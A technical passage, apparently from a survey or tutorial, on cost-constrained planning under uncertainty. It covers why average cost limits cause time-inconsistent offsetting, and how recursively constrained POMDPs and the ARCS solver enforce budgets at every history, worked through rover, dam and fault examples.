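A limit on the variance of total cost can cause the same trouble as a limit on expected cost. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10, with equal probability. One plan then adds 10 in either case, so the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. Another adds 20 after a 0 and 10 after a 10, so the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. If the limit is below 25, the planner has to choose the second plan, and an agent whose first stage costs 0 then seeks out extra losses to keep the variance down.

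### Which budget to plan with

A re-planning agent needs a budget for the rest of the run, and there are at least three ways to set it. Suppose a robot has a budget of 10, with no discounting. The first leg of its route always costs 4. A sensor then gives a good or a bad reading with equal probability. The rest of the original plan costs 9 after a bad reading and 3 after a good one, so the expected total is 4 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 10.

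| Budget for the new plan | After a bad reading | After a good reading | Expected total if the robot spends it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to the original budget | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| What is left on this path | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| What the original plan allowed here | 9 | 3 | 10 |

Resetting the budget ignores the cost of 4 that the robot has already incurred, so the total can exceed the budget. A reset makes more sense when the limit concerns only future risk. Gan and Mandal require every continuation to meet a limit as if the process had just begun there. Even then, an agent cannot forget how it reached its current state. In their example, two equally likely starting states lead to the same third state, where one action earns 1 and costs 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from both the second and the third. An agent that re-plans in the third state using only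 that state's limit always takes the action. If it started in the first state, this breaks the limit of 0 that applied there. Under the best policy, the agent remembers where it started and takes the action only if it started in the second state.

To carry over what is left of the cost limit on the path, the planner subtracts the expected costs so far and, if costs are discounted, rescales the remainder. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), on learning safe policies from recorded data, notes that exact subtraction can keep a policy safe when the environment and policy are both deterministic, but uses a different update for random environments. In the deterministic case only one history can occur, so there are no high costs on one history to offset with low costs on another.

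In the table, this method leaves a budget of 6 after a bad reading, but the original plan needs 9. The cave rover still has its full budget of 5 after a "rocky" reading. That is too little for tunnel A, so the rover turns away, as it would with a reset budget.

Only the allowance from the original plan reproduces that plan. Chow and Pavone give a formula for it. If $r(h)$ is the allowance at history $h$, and $h'$ is the history one step later, then without discounting

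$$r(h') = r(h) + V_C^{\pi^*}(h') - V_C^{\pi^*}(h),$$

where $V_C^{\pi^*}(h)$ is the future cost that the original policy $\pi^*$ expects at $h$. The allowance starts at $\hat{c}$. For the rover it rises to 5 + 8 − 5 = 8 after a "rocky" reading and falls to 5 + 2 − 5 = 2 after a "clear" one. Chow and Pavone prove that, with these allowances, the original policy stays optimal at every later stage. Likewise, in Haviv's example, action $a$ is optimal at state $y$ under the tighter limit of 0.05.

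The formula requires the original policy, so a planner cannot use it to find that policy. A planner can instead treat the allowance as part of the state. Leaving coin flips aside, and again without discounting, the Bellman equation of Chow and Pavone becomes, for beliefs,

$$V(b,r) = \max_{a,\,(r_o)} \Big[ R(b,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b^{a,o}, r_o) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(b,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, r_o \le r.$$

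The planner chooses an action and an allowance $r_o$ for each observation that might follow, and each allowance must be one that some policy can keep within. Only the average of the allowances has to fit the budget, so the rover's planner can choose 8 and 2 when $r$ is 5. Carrying over what is left on the path would force every $r_o$ to equal $r - C(b,a)$. The two plans contradict each other because the original plan relies on unequal allowances and the re-planner then sets equal ones.

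When the state includes the allowance, Bellman's principle holds again, and the solution is time consistent as Carpentier and colleagues define it. The solution still fails Shapiro's test, since the rover has an allowance of 8 after a "rocky" reading only because of a "clear" reading that did not occur. Restoring Bellman's principle therefore does not remove offsetting.

### Keeping the multiplier instead

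An agent could also keep the original multiplier and re-plan without a budget. Apart from ties, this reproduces the original plan too, because with a fixed multiplier on cost, the problem is an ordinary unconstrained one. But the multiplier is only right for the starting point the solver computed it for.

Carpentier and colleagues demonstrate this with a dam that sells electricity over 12 periods. The final water level must be at least 10 with probability 0.9. Their solver found a multiplier of about 62.4, and in 10,000 simulated runs the dam met the target with a frequency of 0.903. When they started the same decision rules in period 3 with a water level of 5, half the original starting level, the frequency fell to 0.833. Rules that also took the required probability as an input reached 0.902 from the same point, though expected revenue was about 5% lower.

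Offsetting also appears in the original dam runs. When the water level falls too far, the policy stops aiming for the target, releases as much water as it can and lets the dam run down towards empty. Carpentier and colleagues regard this as normal for a limit on probability. The 0.9 requirement allows the policy to fail in 10% of runs, and it fails in those where refilling would be most expensive.

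### What happened when planners re-planned

Ho and colleagues tested re-planning by comparing CGCP, the column generation planner of Walraven and Spaan, with a version that updated the belief and the remaining budget at every step and then solved the problem again. They allowed 300 seconds for each new plan. The test problems included their cave example and RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. RockSample(4,4) has a 4 × 4 grid and four rocks. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the remaining budget became negative.

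| Problem | Budget | Reward, one plan | Reward, re-planning | Violation rate, one plan | Violation rate, re-planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 5 | 12.00 | 6.12 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | −1.69 | −2.98 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| RockSample(4,4) | 1 | 10.43 | 1.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| RockSample(5,7) | 1 | 11.98 | 9.64 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| RockSample(7,8) | 1 | 10.78 | 11.17 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 1.61 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

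In the cave example, re-planning removed the violations but halved the reward. The figures fit a rover that always heads for tunnel A, earns 12 after a "clear" reading, and turns away with nothing after a "rocky" one. Taking the detour at the start would have earned 10, so, as Ho and colleagues point out, it beats starting towards tunnel A and then re-planning. Heading for tunnel A is the best first step only if the rover will stick to the original plan, and the planner chose that step without accounting for the later re-planning.

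RockSample(7,8) is the only problem where re-planning earned more, but the difference is well within the error. Re-planning earned 11.17 (standard error 1.53), against 10.78 (standard error 0.19). Ho and colleagues ran the re-planning version 100 times per problem and the others 1,000 times, because re-planning was slow, but the standard error of 0.13 on the violation rate for RockSample(7,8) suggests it was run closer to ten times there. The difference in the tiger problem is also within the error, while the drops in the cave example and RockSample(4,4) are far too large to be chance.

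Ho and colleagues summarise the violations as decreasing, but not to zero. This is accurate for most of the problems, but the violation rate fell to zero in the cave example and rose from 0.51 to 0.78 in RockSample(4,4) and from 0.67 to 0.76 in a version of the tiger problem with a budget of 1.5. The overruns in RockSample(4,4) must have been small. If 78% of runs had exceeded the budget of 1, those runs alone would have pushed the mean cost above 0.78, but the measured mean was 0.72, with a standard error of 0.04.

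Re-planning cannot prevent every violation, partly because each new plan can still offset high costs after some observations with low costs after others. Suppose the remaining budget is 1, and an action leads with equal probability to a situation where the lowest possible cost is 2 or to one where the agent can finish at no cost. The expected cost can be kept to 1, so the planner may choose the action. If the bad situation follows, the agent re-plans with a budget of 1 and finds no option within it. The rover avoided this problem because it could still turn away after the reading.

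### Where the fault lies

Haviv (1996) blames the form of the constraint and proposes a sample-path constraint, which requires the limit to hold in practically every run, not just on average. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent in some classes of problem but lead to different optimal policies in many others.

Chong and colleagues first defend Bellman's principle. It says that the rest of the policy must be optimal, but they ask why it should be optimal for the *same* problem. If the limit is adjusted to 0.05 at state $y$, the principle holds. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, since one could fairly object that a limit should not change because of what happened earlier. They are even more doubtful about "Squander or save", where the adjusted limit becomes absurdly loose.

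Chong and colleagues also find a flaw in Haviv's remedy, which Haviv had noticed too. In Haviv's example, half of all runs end up in chain 1, where the share of bad states is 0.2, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.125 on every run. They suggest that constraints should cover only what the agent controls. The agent at $y$ has no influence over chain 1, so the designer should limit bad states only in chains 2 and 3. Action $b$ is then optimal from both $x$ and $y$.

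This works well when chance alone decides whether the system enters chain 1. It is harder to apply if an earlier action makes chain 1 more likely. Leaving the chain out would then let the agent enter unavoidable danger without penalty, so the designer would have to count the danger against the earlier action. Chong and colleagues consider a version in which the agent has choices at $x$, but argue only that a limit at $x$ would still misrepresent the effect of actions at $y$. Separating chance from the agent's choices is even harder in a POMDP, because the agent controls whether it enters a tunnel but not whether the tunnel has rocks.

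Ho and colleagues accept that the rover's behaviour is "mathematically correct" under the C-POMDP. They call it pathological because it is unsuitable for some applications, especially safety-critical ones. This is a claim about what designers want, which a proof cannot settle. They accordingly conclude only that their alternative can be more desirable for some applications.

In *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees*, a poster from the same research project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Rossi, Feather and colleagues (2023) attribute the behaviour to a "mismatch between operational requirements and constraint formulation". But their sample requirements include a probability of hardware failure below 0.00001, which reads most naturally as a limit on an average over everything that might happen on the mission. Suppose a warning occurs on one mission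 in 20,000, and the rover drives on at a 10% risk of failure. That adds 0.000005 to the overall probability, half of what the requirement permits. If the mission team objects to that drive, the written requirement omits something they want.

### When an average is the right requirement

An average limit suits the fuel bill of a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 trucks have a budget of 5 units each, and each truck burns 8 on a slow road and 2 on a fast one, with equal probability. The expected bill is 5,000 units. If road conditions are independent, the standard deviation is about 95, or less than 2% of the bill. Trucks on fast roads save the extra fuel that trucks on slow roads burn, so a truck that re-plans on a slow road with a budget of 5 would cut its consumption needlessly. It should keep the 8 units that the fleet's plan allowed it.

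Offsetting across trucks depends on their road conditions being independent. If one storm slows every road at once, each of the 1,000 trucks burns 8, for a total of 8,000. The average over possible weather is still 5 per truck, but no truck is on a fast road to offset the excess. In that storm, offsetting across histories is as hypothetical for the fleet as it is for a single rover.

There is a case for limiting average damage even with a single rover, because at launch the plan to enter tunnel A has the same expected damage as the detour and earns 2 more reward. A team that cares only about expected damage at launch should prefer that plan and stop the rover from re-planning, which would lose about half the reward. This argument is less convincing once the "rocky" reading arrives.

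Much depends on whether the people responsible would let the plan continue after seeing what the agent has seen. Operators of online services often would not. Gan and Mandal note that these operators track failures continuously against an error budget, and that using it up can trigger a freeze on new software releases. Such an operator reassesses the limit throughout the run, which a single average calculated before the start does not account for.

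## Recursive constraints: a cost limit at every history

An operator who reassesses risk during a run needs a limit that applies throughout the run. Ho and colleagues add such a limit to the planning problem in their recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP). It has the same states, observations, rewards, costs and budget as a C-POMDP, but the budget must hold at every history the policy can reach. At each history, the planner adds the expected cost of the agent's past actions to the expected cost of its future actions.

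### Past cost plus future cost

For a history $h_t$ of $t$ steps, the past cost is

$$W(h_t) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau\, C(b_\tau,a_\tau), \qquad C(b,a) = \sum_s C(s,a)\,b(s).$$

Each term is the expected cost of one action, under the belief the agent held when it acted. The future cost is the cost-value of the rest of the policy, $V_C^\pi(h_t)$, which the formula below discounts by $\gamma^t$ because it begins $t$ steps late. The RC-POMDP asks for the policy with the highest reward-value that satisfies

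$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^\pi(h_t) \le \hat{c} \qquad \text{at every reachable history } h_t.$$

$W$ is zero at the start, so the first of these inequalities is the C-POMDP constraint. Any policy that satisfies all of them also meets the average limit.

It is often easier to work with the remaining budget $d(h_t) = (\hat{c} - W(h_t))/\gamma^t$. The constraint then becomes $V_C^\pi(h_t) \le d(h_t)$, and the agent can update $d$ one step at a time:

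$$d(h_0) = \hat{c}, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the budget is 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. An action with an expected cost of 1 leaves 9. Costs at the next step are discounted by 0.9, so the budget for that step is 9/0.9, or 10 again. If the next action has an expected cost of 4, the budget falls to 6/0.9, or about 6.7.

The update does not use the new observation, so the remaining cost limit is the same whatever the agent observes after an action. A low expected cost after one observation therefore cannot raise the limit after another.

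Low costs early in a run can still offset high costs later, and discounting makes this easier. If the cave rover's problem had $\gamma = 0.9$, five steps without cost would raise the remaining budget from 5 to about 8.5. The rover could then enter tunnel A after a "rocky" reading, at an expected cost of 8, even though waiting does not change the rocks. Walraven and Spaan's objection to discounted costs applies here too. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem in the cave example by setting $\gamma$ very close to 1.

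The designer can also choose how many steps of the run the constraint covers. A policy is $k$-admissible if the inequality holds at all reachable histories of fewer than $k$ steps. With $k = 1$, the constraint applies only at the start, which gives the C-POMDP. With $k = \infty$, it applies at every reachable history, and Ho and colleagues call such a policy admissible. Their theorems and algorithm concern this case.

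For a finite $k$, only the longest constrained histories need checking. The sum of past and future cost at a history is the average of the sums one step later, so if every history of $k-1$ steps is within budget, all the shorter ones are too. The cave rover needs only $k = 2$, since its problem appears after one action and one reading. But if a second reading came later, a policy with $k = 2$ could again balance a high cost after one result against a low cost after the other.

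### Which plans the rover may still follow

With no discounting and a budget of 5, three plans for the cave rover are worth comparing.

| Plan | Highest expected total at any history | Reward | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter tunnel A whatever the reading | 8 | 12 | No |
| Head for tunnel A, but turn away after "rocky" | 5 or less | 6 | Yes |
| Take the detour from the start | 5 | 10 | Yes |

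The first plan violates the cost limit at the "rocky" history, where the rover has incurred no cost so far but its expected future cost is 8. Of the other two plans, the detour has a higher reward, so it is the optimal RC-POMDP policy.

The rover that planned with an average limit and then re-planned ended up with the second plan. An RC-POMDP planner avoids this because, before the first step, it accounts for the rover being unable to enter the tunnel after a "rocky" reading. It therefore assigns a value of 6 instead of 12 to heading for tunnel A and chooses the detour.

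Zhitnikov and Indelman describe the same problem in planners that search a tree of possible futures. These planners enforce the average cost limit only at the root of the tree and don't account for later planning sessions enforcing it again. Zhitnikov and Indelman say that a recursive version of the averaged constraint fixes the problem.

### A limit on the running total

The definition refers to the future at every history, but when costs cannot be negative and $k = \infty$, it only requires that the running total $W$ never exceed $\hat{c}$ on any path the policy can follow.

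One direction is immediate. If costs are never negative, the future cost $V_C^\pi(h_t)$ is at least zero, so the constraint forces $W(h_t) \le \hat{c}$.

For the other direction, suppose that $W$ stays at or below $\hat{c}$ at every reachable history. Along any path $W$ can only rise, so it approaches some final total $W_\infty$, which is also at most $\hat{c}$. The sum in the constraint is the expected value of this final total, given the history so far:

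$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[W_\infty \mid h_t] \le \hat{c}.$$

An average of numbers that are all at most $\hat{c}$ is at most $\hat{c}$, so the constraint holds.

A policy is therefore admissible exactly when its remaining budget never becomes negative, so Ho and colleagues can measure the violation rate in simulation by checking the sign of $d$, without estimating future costs.

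The equivalence fails if some costs are negative. Suppose the budget is 5, and an agent incurs a cost of 6 and is then certain to recover 2 by refueling. Past plus future cost never exceeds 4, so the recursive constraint holds even though the running total reached 6. If the cost is fuel used and the budget is the size of the tank, the vehicle would run out of fuel before it could refuel.

The RC-POMDP sets a hard limit on expected cost, as judged at the time of acting, so the realised cost can still exceed the limit. A rover that enters tunnel A after a "clear" reading adds an expected cost of 2 to its running total, but in one case out of five it hits rocks and incurs a cost of 10, twice its budget.

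The allowance formula for rare histories also applies to hidden states, with the probability of the state replacing the probability of the history. If the remaining budget is $d$ and the belief gives state $s$ probability $b(s)$, an action may cost up to $d/b(s)$ in that state, provided that it costs nothing in the others. With a budget of 1, the agent may accept a 1% risk of damage worth 100. If a warning raises the risk to 5%, the expected cost rises to 5 and the action is no longer allowed. Ho and colleagues intend this behavior and want any remaining overruns to come only from uncertainty about the state.

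### Why coin flips no longer help

An optimal C-POMDP policy may need to choose actions at random. Ho and colleagues prove that an RC-POMDP with $k = \infty$ has a deterministic optimal policy if it has any admissible policy.

The proof uses the fact that a history records the agent's own actions. Suppose an optimal policy randomises between actions $a$ and $a'$ at some history. Every later history includes whichever action was taken, so the two branches have no histories in common. If the branch after $a$ exceeds the cost limit at any history, the randomised policy reaches that history with positive probability and is also inadmissible. Each branch must therefore be admissible on its own. The randomised policy's reward is an average of the rewards from the two branches, so always taking the better branch gives at least as much reward.

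Repeating this step at every history where the policy randomises gives a deterministic policy. There may be infinitely many such histories, but with discounting the late ones contribute almost nothing, so the argument still holds in the limit.

In Kim and colleagues' problem, for example, acting at once costs 1 against a budget of 0.95. A C-POMDP agent does so with probability 0.95 and earns 0.95 on average. An RC-POMDP agent can never act at once, because the history that follows would be over budget, so it waits one step and then acts. The delay discounts the reward by a factor of 0.9, and the state is still good with probability 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The loss of reward is larger in the earlier example with three policies, where the recursive constraint rules out even a 1% chance of the extreme policy and cuts the best reward from 10 to 5.

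### Belief and remaining budget together

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can choose its actions from the belief alone, but in an RC-POMDP it also needs to know how much of the cost limit remains. Two histories can lead to the same belief but leave 6 units of cost in one case and 1 in the other, and the agent can then take an action with an expected cost of 4 only in the first case.

Ho and colleagues show that the current belief and remaining budget, $(b,d)$, are enough to choose the best action. The next belief depends on the current belief, the action and the observation, and the next remaining budget depends on the current budget, the belief and the action. Nothing else about the past affects either of them, so the pair is a Markov state. In a C-POMDP, no summary of the agent's own past is enough, because the best action also depends on histories that did not occur.

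With this state, Bellman's principle of optimality holds again. The best reward-value satisfies

$$V_R^*(b,d) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_R^*\big(b^{a,o}, d'\big) \Big], \qquad d' = \frac{d - C(b,a)}{\gamma},$$

where the maximum runs over the actions that leave an admissible continuation after every possible observation. An agent that re-plans from its current belief and remaining budget finds its original plan again, or one that is just as good.

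Ho and colleagues allow an action $a$ only if the expected cost of taking it and then continuing is at most $d$. By itself, this test would allow offsetting again, because the expected cost averages over observations, and several good continuations could make up for a bad one. Their proof prevents this by assigning infinite cost to every pair $(b,d)$ that has no admissible continuation. Any action that might lead to such a pair, however rarely, then has infinite expected cost and is ruled out.

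The remaining problem is an ordinary unconstrained POMDP on the pairs $(b,d)$. Each round of Bellman updates reduces the largest difference between two reward estimates by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to a single reward function. The proof needs a starting estimate that assigns infinite cost to pairs with no admissible continuation and a cost of at most $d$ to all others. A planner that started with infinite cost everywhere would reject every action in every round and never find a plan. Finding which pairs have an admissible continuation is therefore a large part of the work. Only the reward function is unique, since two optimal policies can have different costs.

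This convergence is not guaranteed for constraints on later histories. Gan and Mandal limit the future cost in each state with a fixed threshold. Their method has to update sets of reachable reward and cost values, and its operator is generally not a contraction.

A similar, older construction exists for problems in which the agent sees the state. *Dynamic Programming in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* requires a discounted loss to stay below a given value with probability 1, and shows that dynamic programming can solve this as a standard problem without constraints. An RC-POMDP applies the same requirement to beliefs, with $C(b,a)$ as the loss. It also resembles the sample-path constraint that Haviv proposed in 1996, except that it limits the cost the agent expects at each step, not the cost it actually incurs.

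### Bad news that the agent cannot avoid

Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of a fault that the agent will notice after the first step. The repair costs 20 whatever the agent does, and the budget is 1. The fault adds only 0.2 to the average cost, so a C-POMDP has 0.8 of the budget left for other costs. The RC-POMDP has no admissible policy, because the expected cost is 20 once the agent notices the fault, and no earlier choice could have prevented this.

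How large a budget would be enough? Let $D(b)$ be the smallest budget with which some policy is admissible from belief $b$. It satisfies

$$D(b) = \min_a \Big[ C(b,a) + \gamma \max_o D(b^{a,o}) \Big],$$

where the inner maximum covers the observations that can follow $a$. The corresponding formula for a C-POMDP has an average over observations in place of the maximum. The recursive constraint therefore averages over hidden states but takes the worst case over observations, and for the machine this raises the smallest workable budget from 0.2 to 20. The probability of the fault makes no difference. A chance of one in a million would also require a budget of 20.

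Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, use a recursion of nearly the same form for robots that must recover from an unknown fault with limited resources. In their deterministic version, the reserve a robot needs is the amount a diagnostic action uses plus the largest reserve needed after any of its results. But a robot can sometimes lower that maximum before it knows what is wrong. They describe a rescue robot in a mine whose readings could mean either a methane leak or a fire. The robot can use 6% of its battery to find out which it is, or use the same amount to open ventilation doors. Once the doors are open, it can leave by the main shaft in either case.

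If no such action exists, the designer could raise the budget to 20. That would allow the repair, but it would also let the agent incur a cost of 20 in the 99% of runs without a fault. Keeping the average limit of 1 and adding a recursive limit of 20 would prevent this. However, low costs elsewhere could then still offset costs of up to 20 on rare histories, and the optimal policy might again need a coin flip.

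The designer could also follow Chong and colleagues' suggestion to limit only what the agent controls, by leaving the 20 for the repair out of the cost and counting only what the agent incurs beyond it. As before, this is simple only if the agent's actions cannot make the fault more likely.

### Fallback rules

A deployed agent must act even when no action is admissible. When the algorithm of Ho and colleagues finds no feasible action at a history, it uses the one with the lowest expected cost. Guo and Wang's planner for noisy problems limits the probability of failure under every fault still consistent with the evidence. If no plan meets the limit, the planner uses a recovery policy that it has already certified for all of those faults, or, if it has none, the plan with the lowest worst-case risk.

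These rules are sensible after the agent learns that something has gone wrong, but they work less well before then. In the machine example, no policy is admissible at the start, so an agent that strictly follows the lowest-cost rule ignores reward from its first step, even though the fault will probably never occur. It can return to normal planning once it has ruled the fault out. If the fault could appear at any time, the agent can never rule it out, so a 1% risk makes it give up reward for the whole run.

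A fallback rule that excuses costs after bad news fixes this but creates a different problem. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe road and a shortcut with a 1% chance of a landslide that costs 20. If the plan is to take the lowest-cost action available after a landslide, the shortcut has an expected cost of only 0.2 and meets the limit, although the strict constraint would have ruled it out. A fallback rule should therefore excuse only costs that the agent could not have avoided, which again requires separating the effects of chance from those of the agent's choices.

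Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, assign a large constant cost to problems with no feasible solution. Such problems arise less often with their method because it permits unequal allowances like those described earlier. For the machine, it could allow a cost of 20 after a fault and zero otherwise, which averages 0.2.

Their constraint can use a risk measure between the average and the worst case. One of their examples adds to the mean cost a penalty for the amount by which costs exceed the mean. With full weight on the penalty, the machine's fault scores 0.2 + 0.01 × 19.8, or about 0.4, within its budget of 1. The rover's plan to enter tunnel A regardless scores 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, over its budget of 5. The measure rejects only the rover's plan because the rover's average cost was already at the limit. For non-negative costs,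 the penalty cannot exceed the mean, so over a single step the constraint is no stricter than a C-POMDP with half the budget, and rare histories could still have very high costs.

### Damage that comes to light later

The terms of $W$ do not change after the agent has acted. Suppose the rover enters a stretch of tunnel after a "clear" reading, which adds 2 to its running total and leaves a budget of 3. It then detects its wheels hitting rocks. The damage is now certain and has a cost of 10, but the remaining budget is still 3, and the planner may use it for further risks. The rover's expected total cost, given everything it knows, can then be as high as 13.

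The RC-POMDP therefore limits the sum of each action's expected cost at the time it was taken. This sum is not quite the conditional cost of the history, which would take account of all the evidence up to that point. Even if the rover finds no rocks, the 2 still counts toward the limit. The expected costs are correct on average, since a 20% chance of a cost of 10 comes to 2, but they can be far off for the agent's particular history.

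Updating them would have a drawback too. If the planner replaced the 2 with 10 when the rover discovered the damage, that history would be over budget whatever the rover did next. Any plan that could lead to such a discovery would be inadmissible, so the rover could not enter tunnel A even after a "clear" reading. The constraint would become a worst-case limit on every cost the agent can detect. The RC-POMDP fixes each charge when the agent acts, so it still allows reasonable risks that turn out badly.

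This makes sense for damage but not for a supply that can run out. A vehicle that expected to burn 5 litres and burned 8 has 3 litres fewer than its running total implies. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) notes that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". The designer can instead include the fuel level in the state and assign the cost to an empty tank, so that a reading from the fuel gauge changes the expected future cost.

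### Acting before looking

In the cave example, the rover always gets a sensor reading. Suppose it could switch the sensor off. The probability of rocks when it enters tunnel A would then be 0.5, so the expected cost would be 5, exactly the budget. Entering tunnel A without a reading would be admissible and earn 12. With the sensor on, the best admissible plan is the detour, which earns 10, so an RC-POMDP planner that controls the sensor would switch it off.

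The rover follows the same route, with the same 50% chance of rocks, whether it enters without taking a reading or takes one and enters regardless. The recursive constraint permits the first and forbids the second because the rover knows more in the second case. People often judge a risk by what the person taking it knew, which supports the distinction. But the constraint also gives an agent a reason to avoid warnings, so it is a poor fit for a robot that can choose when to use its sensors.

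In a C-POMDP, a free observation cannot lower the best achievable reward, because the agent can always ignore it and get the same average reward and cost as before. The recursive constraint removes this guarantee because the agent is no longer free to ignore a warning.

Operations researchers met a similar difficulty in chance-constrained problems, which limit the probability of breaking a requirement. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information has negative value and perfect information is worse than a limited sample. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* treats these as two separate anomalies. In 1985 Jagannathan recast such problems with a utility function, which removed both anomalies. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming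 Models”* objects that the recast problem is not equivalent to the original, so it does not refute examples like Blau's.

For a robot, the simplest remedy is to make the reading compulsory before a risky action, as it is in the cave. The designer could also add a cost for skipping it. Zhitnikov and Indelman offer some protection in another way, by requiring the robot to be safe with a given probability both after each observation and just before it, when the robot has moved but not yet sensed anything. If the required probability were 0.9, the rover could not enter tunnel A without a reading, because its chance of avoiding rocks would be 0.5.

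A cost limit at every history rules out the large gamble but still leaves the rover some reason not to take a sensor reading. If a tunnel were clear with probability 0.92, the rover could enter without a reading. After a "rocky" reading from a sensor that is right 80% of the time, that probability would fall to about 0.74, and the rover would have to stay out.

### A worst-case limit on realised cost

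McMahan and Zhu study a stricter rule, the anytime constraint, for problems in which the agent sees both the state and each cost as it arises. The rule requires the realised total cost to stay within the budget at every moment, with probability 1. The resulting problem is similar in structure to the RC-POMDP. The agent needs the cost so far as part of its state, and a deterministic policy is always enough. The proof replaces each random choice with the highest-value action among those it could select.

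Ho and colleagues consider a worst-case limit too conservative when the state is hidden. In the cave, a noisy sensor can never rule out rocks, which would incur a cost of 10, so with a worst-case budget of 5 the rover must stay out of tunnel A however many readings it takes. After ten independent "clear" readings in a row, the probability of rocks is about one in a million, so entering adds about 0.00001 to the running total under the recursive constraint.

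For the machine with a 1% fault, the table compares the smallest budget under each of the three limits that makes at least one policy feasible, both when the agent observes the fault before incurring the cost of 20 and when it does not.

| Limit on cost | Agent notices the fault first | Agent never notices it |
|---|---|---|
| Average at the start (C-POMDP) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recursive (RC-POMDP) | 20 | 0.2 |
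| Worst case on realised cost | 20 | 20 |

Of the three constraints, only the recursive one varies in strictness with what the agent observes. It ranges from as permissive as an average limit, when the agent observes nothing, to as strict as a worst-case limit, when the agent observes everything before it incurs any cost.

McMahan and Zhu also prove that the best achievable reward under an anytime constraint can jump when the budget changes slightly, and the same happens in an RC-POMDP. The cave rover's best reward is 10 for any budget from 5 up to just below 8. At 8 it jumps to 12, because the rover may then enter tunnel A after a "rocky" reading. In a C-POMDP, coin flips smooth out such jumps. A designer who uses a recursive constraint therefore has to estimate costs carefully. With a budget of 5, the rover could no longer take the detour if it cost 5.01 instead of 5.

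The best policy is also hard to compute. McMahan and Zhu show that finding it under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. This holds even with a single state, because the agent's choices can encode the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack for the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. When nothing is hidden and every cost is fixed in advance, expected and realised costs are the same, so the problem is also NP-hard under the recursive constraint. With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies an anytime constraint is NP-hard, regardless of its reward.

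## Algorithms that enforce the limit at every history

Solving RC-POMDPs is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on all of them, but a solver can still succeed on many. Ho and colleagues wrote the first solver, ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search). It handles a single kind of cost and does all its planning before the agent acts. If it finishes, the policy it returns is guaranteed to be admissible. Planners that search again before every action can handle much larger problems, but they don't guarantee admissibility.

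### How ARCS builds a policy

ARCS first uses SARSOP, a standard POMDP solver, to look for the policy with the lowest expected cost, ignoring reward. The agent falls back on this policy wherever the rest of the plan ends.

ARCS then grows a tree of histories from the initial belief. Each node holds a belief $b$, a remaining budget $d$, and upper and lower bounds on the expected reward and cost from that point. For a new node, the minimum-cost policy gives the lower bound on reward and the upper bound on cost. The upper bound on reward and the lower bound on cost come from the Fast Informed Bound, a quick approximation that ARCS calculates separately for reward and cost.

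ARCS begins each round by walking down the tree to add new nodes. With probability 0.5, it picks actions and observations at random. Otherwise it uses SARSOP's heuristic. It takes the action with the highest upper bound on reward, provided the action's lower bound on cost fits the remaining budget. It then picks the observation that contributes most to the gap between the reward bounds at the root.

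Next, ARCS performs a backup, which updates the bounds at each node it visited using the bounds of the nodes below. Among the actions whose upper bound on cost is at most $d$, the policy adopts the one with the highest lower bound on reward. This cost test alone would still allow offsetting.

ARCS prevents this by pruning. It deletes a node if the lower bound on its cost exceeds $d$, because no policy can be admissible from there. It then deletes every action that might lead to that node, even if the observation leading there is unlikely. It also deletes an action if its best possible reward is lower than the reward guaranteed by another action already certified as admissible.

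In the cave, entering tunnel A exceeds the budget at the "rocky" node, so the backup assigns a value of only 6 to heading for the tunnel. ARCS therefore chooses the detour at the root.

### Certifying the rest of the run

A finite tree covers a limited number of steps, but the constraint applies to every later history too. ARCS needs to know how long the minimum-cost policy can run from a leaf before it might use up the remaining budget. Let $C_{\max}$ be the highest expected cost that this policy can incur in one step, at any belief. Over $k$ steps, it costs at most

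$$C_{\max}\left(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}\right) = C_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

The admissible-horizon lemma of Ho and colleagues gives the largest whole number $k$ for which this is at most $d$:

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\log\big(1 - (d/C_{\max})(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log \gamma} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $d = 5$. The fraction is log 0.5 / log 0.9, or about 6.6, so $k = 6$. Six steps cost at most 4.69, while seven could cost 5.22. With $d = 9$, the policy can run for 21 steps. With $d = 10$ it can run forever, because the discounted costs of an endless run add up to at most 10.

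In general, ARCS sets $k = \infty$ at a leaf if $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma) \le d$, or if $d$ is not negative and the minimum-cost policy has an expected cost of zero from that leaf. If $d$ is negative, ARCS sets $k = 0$.

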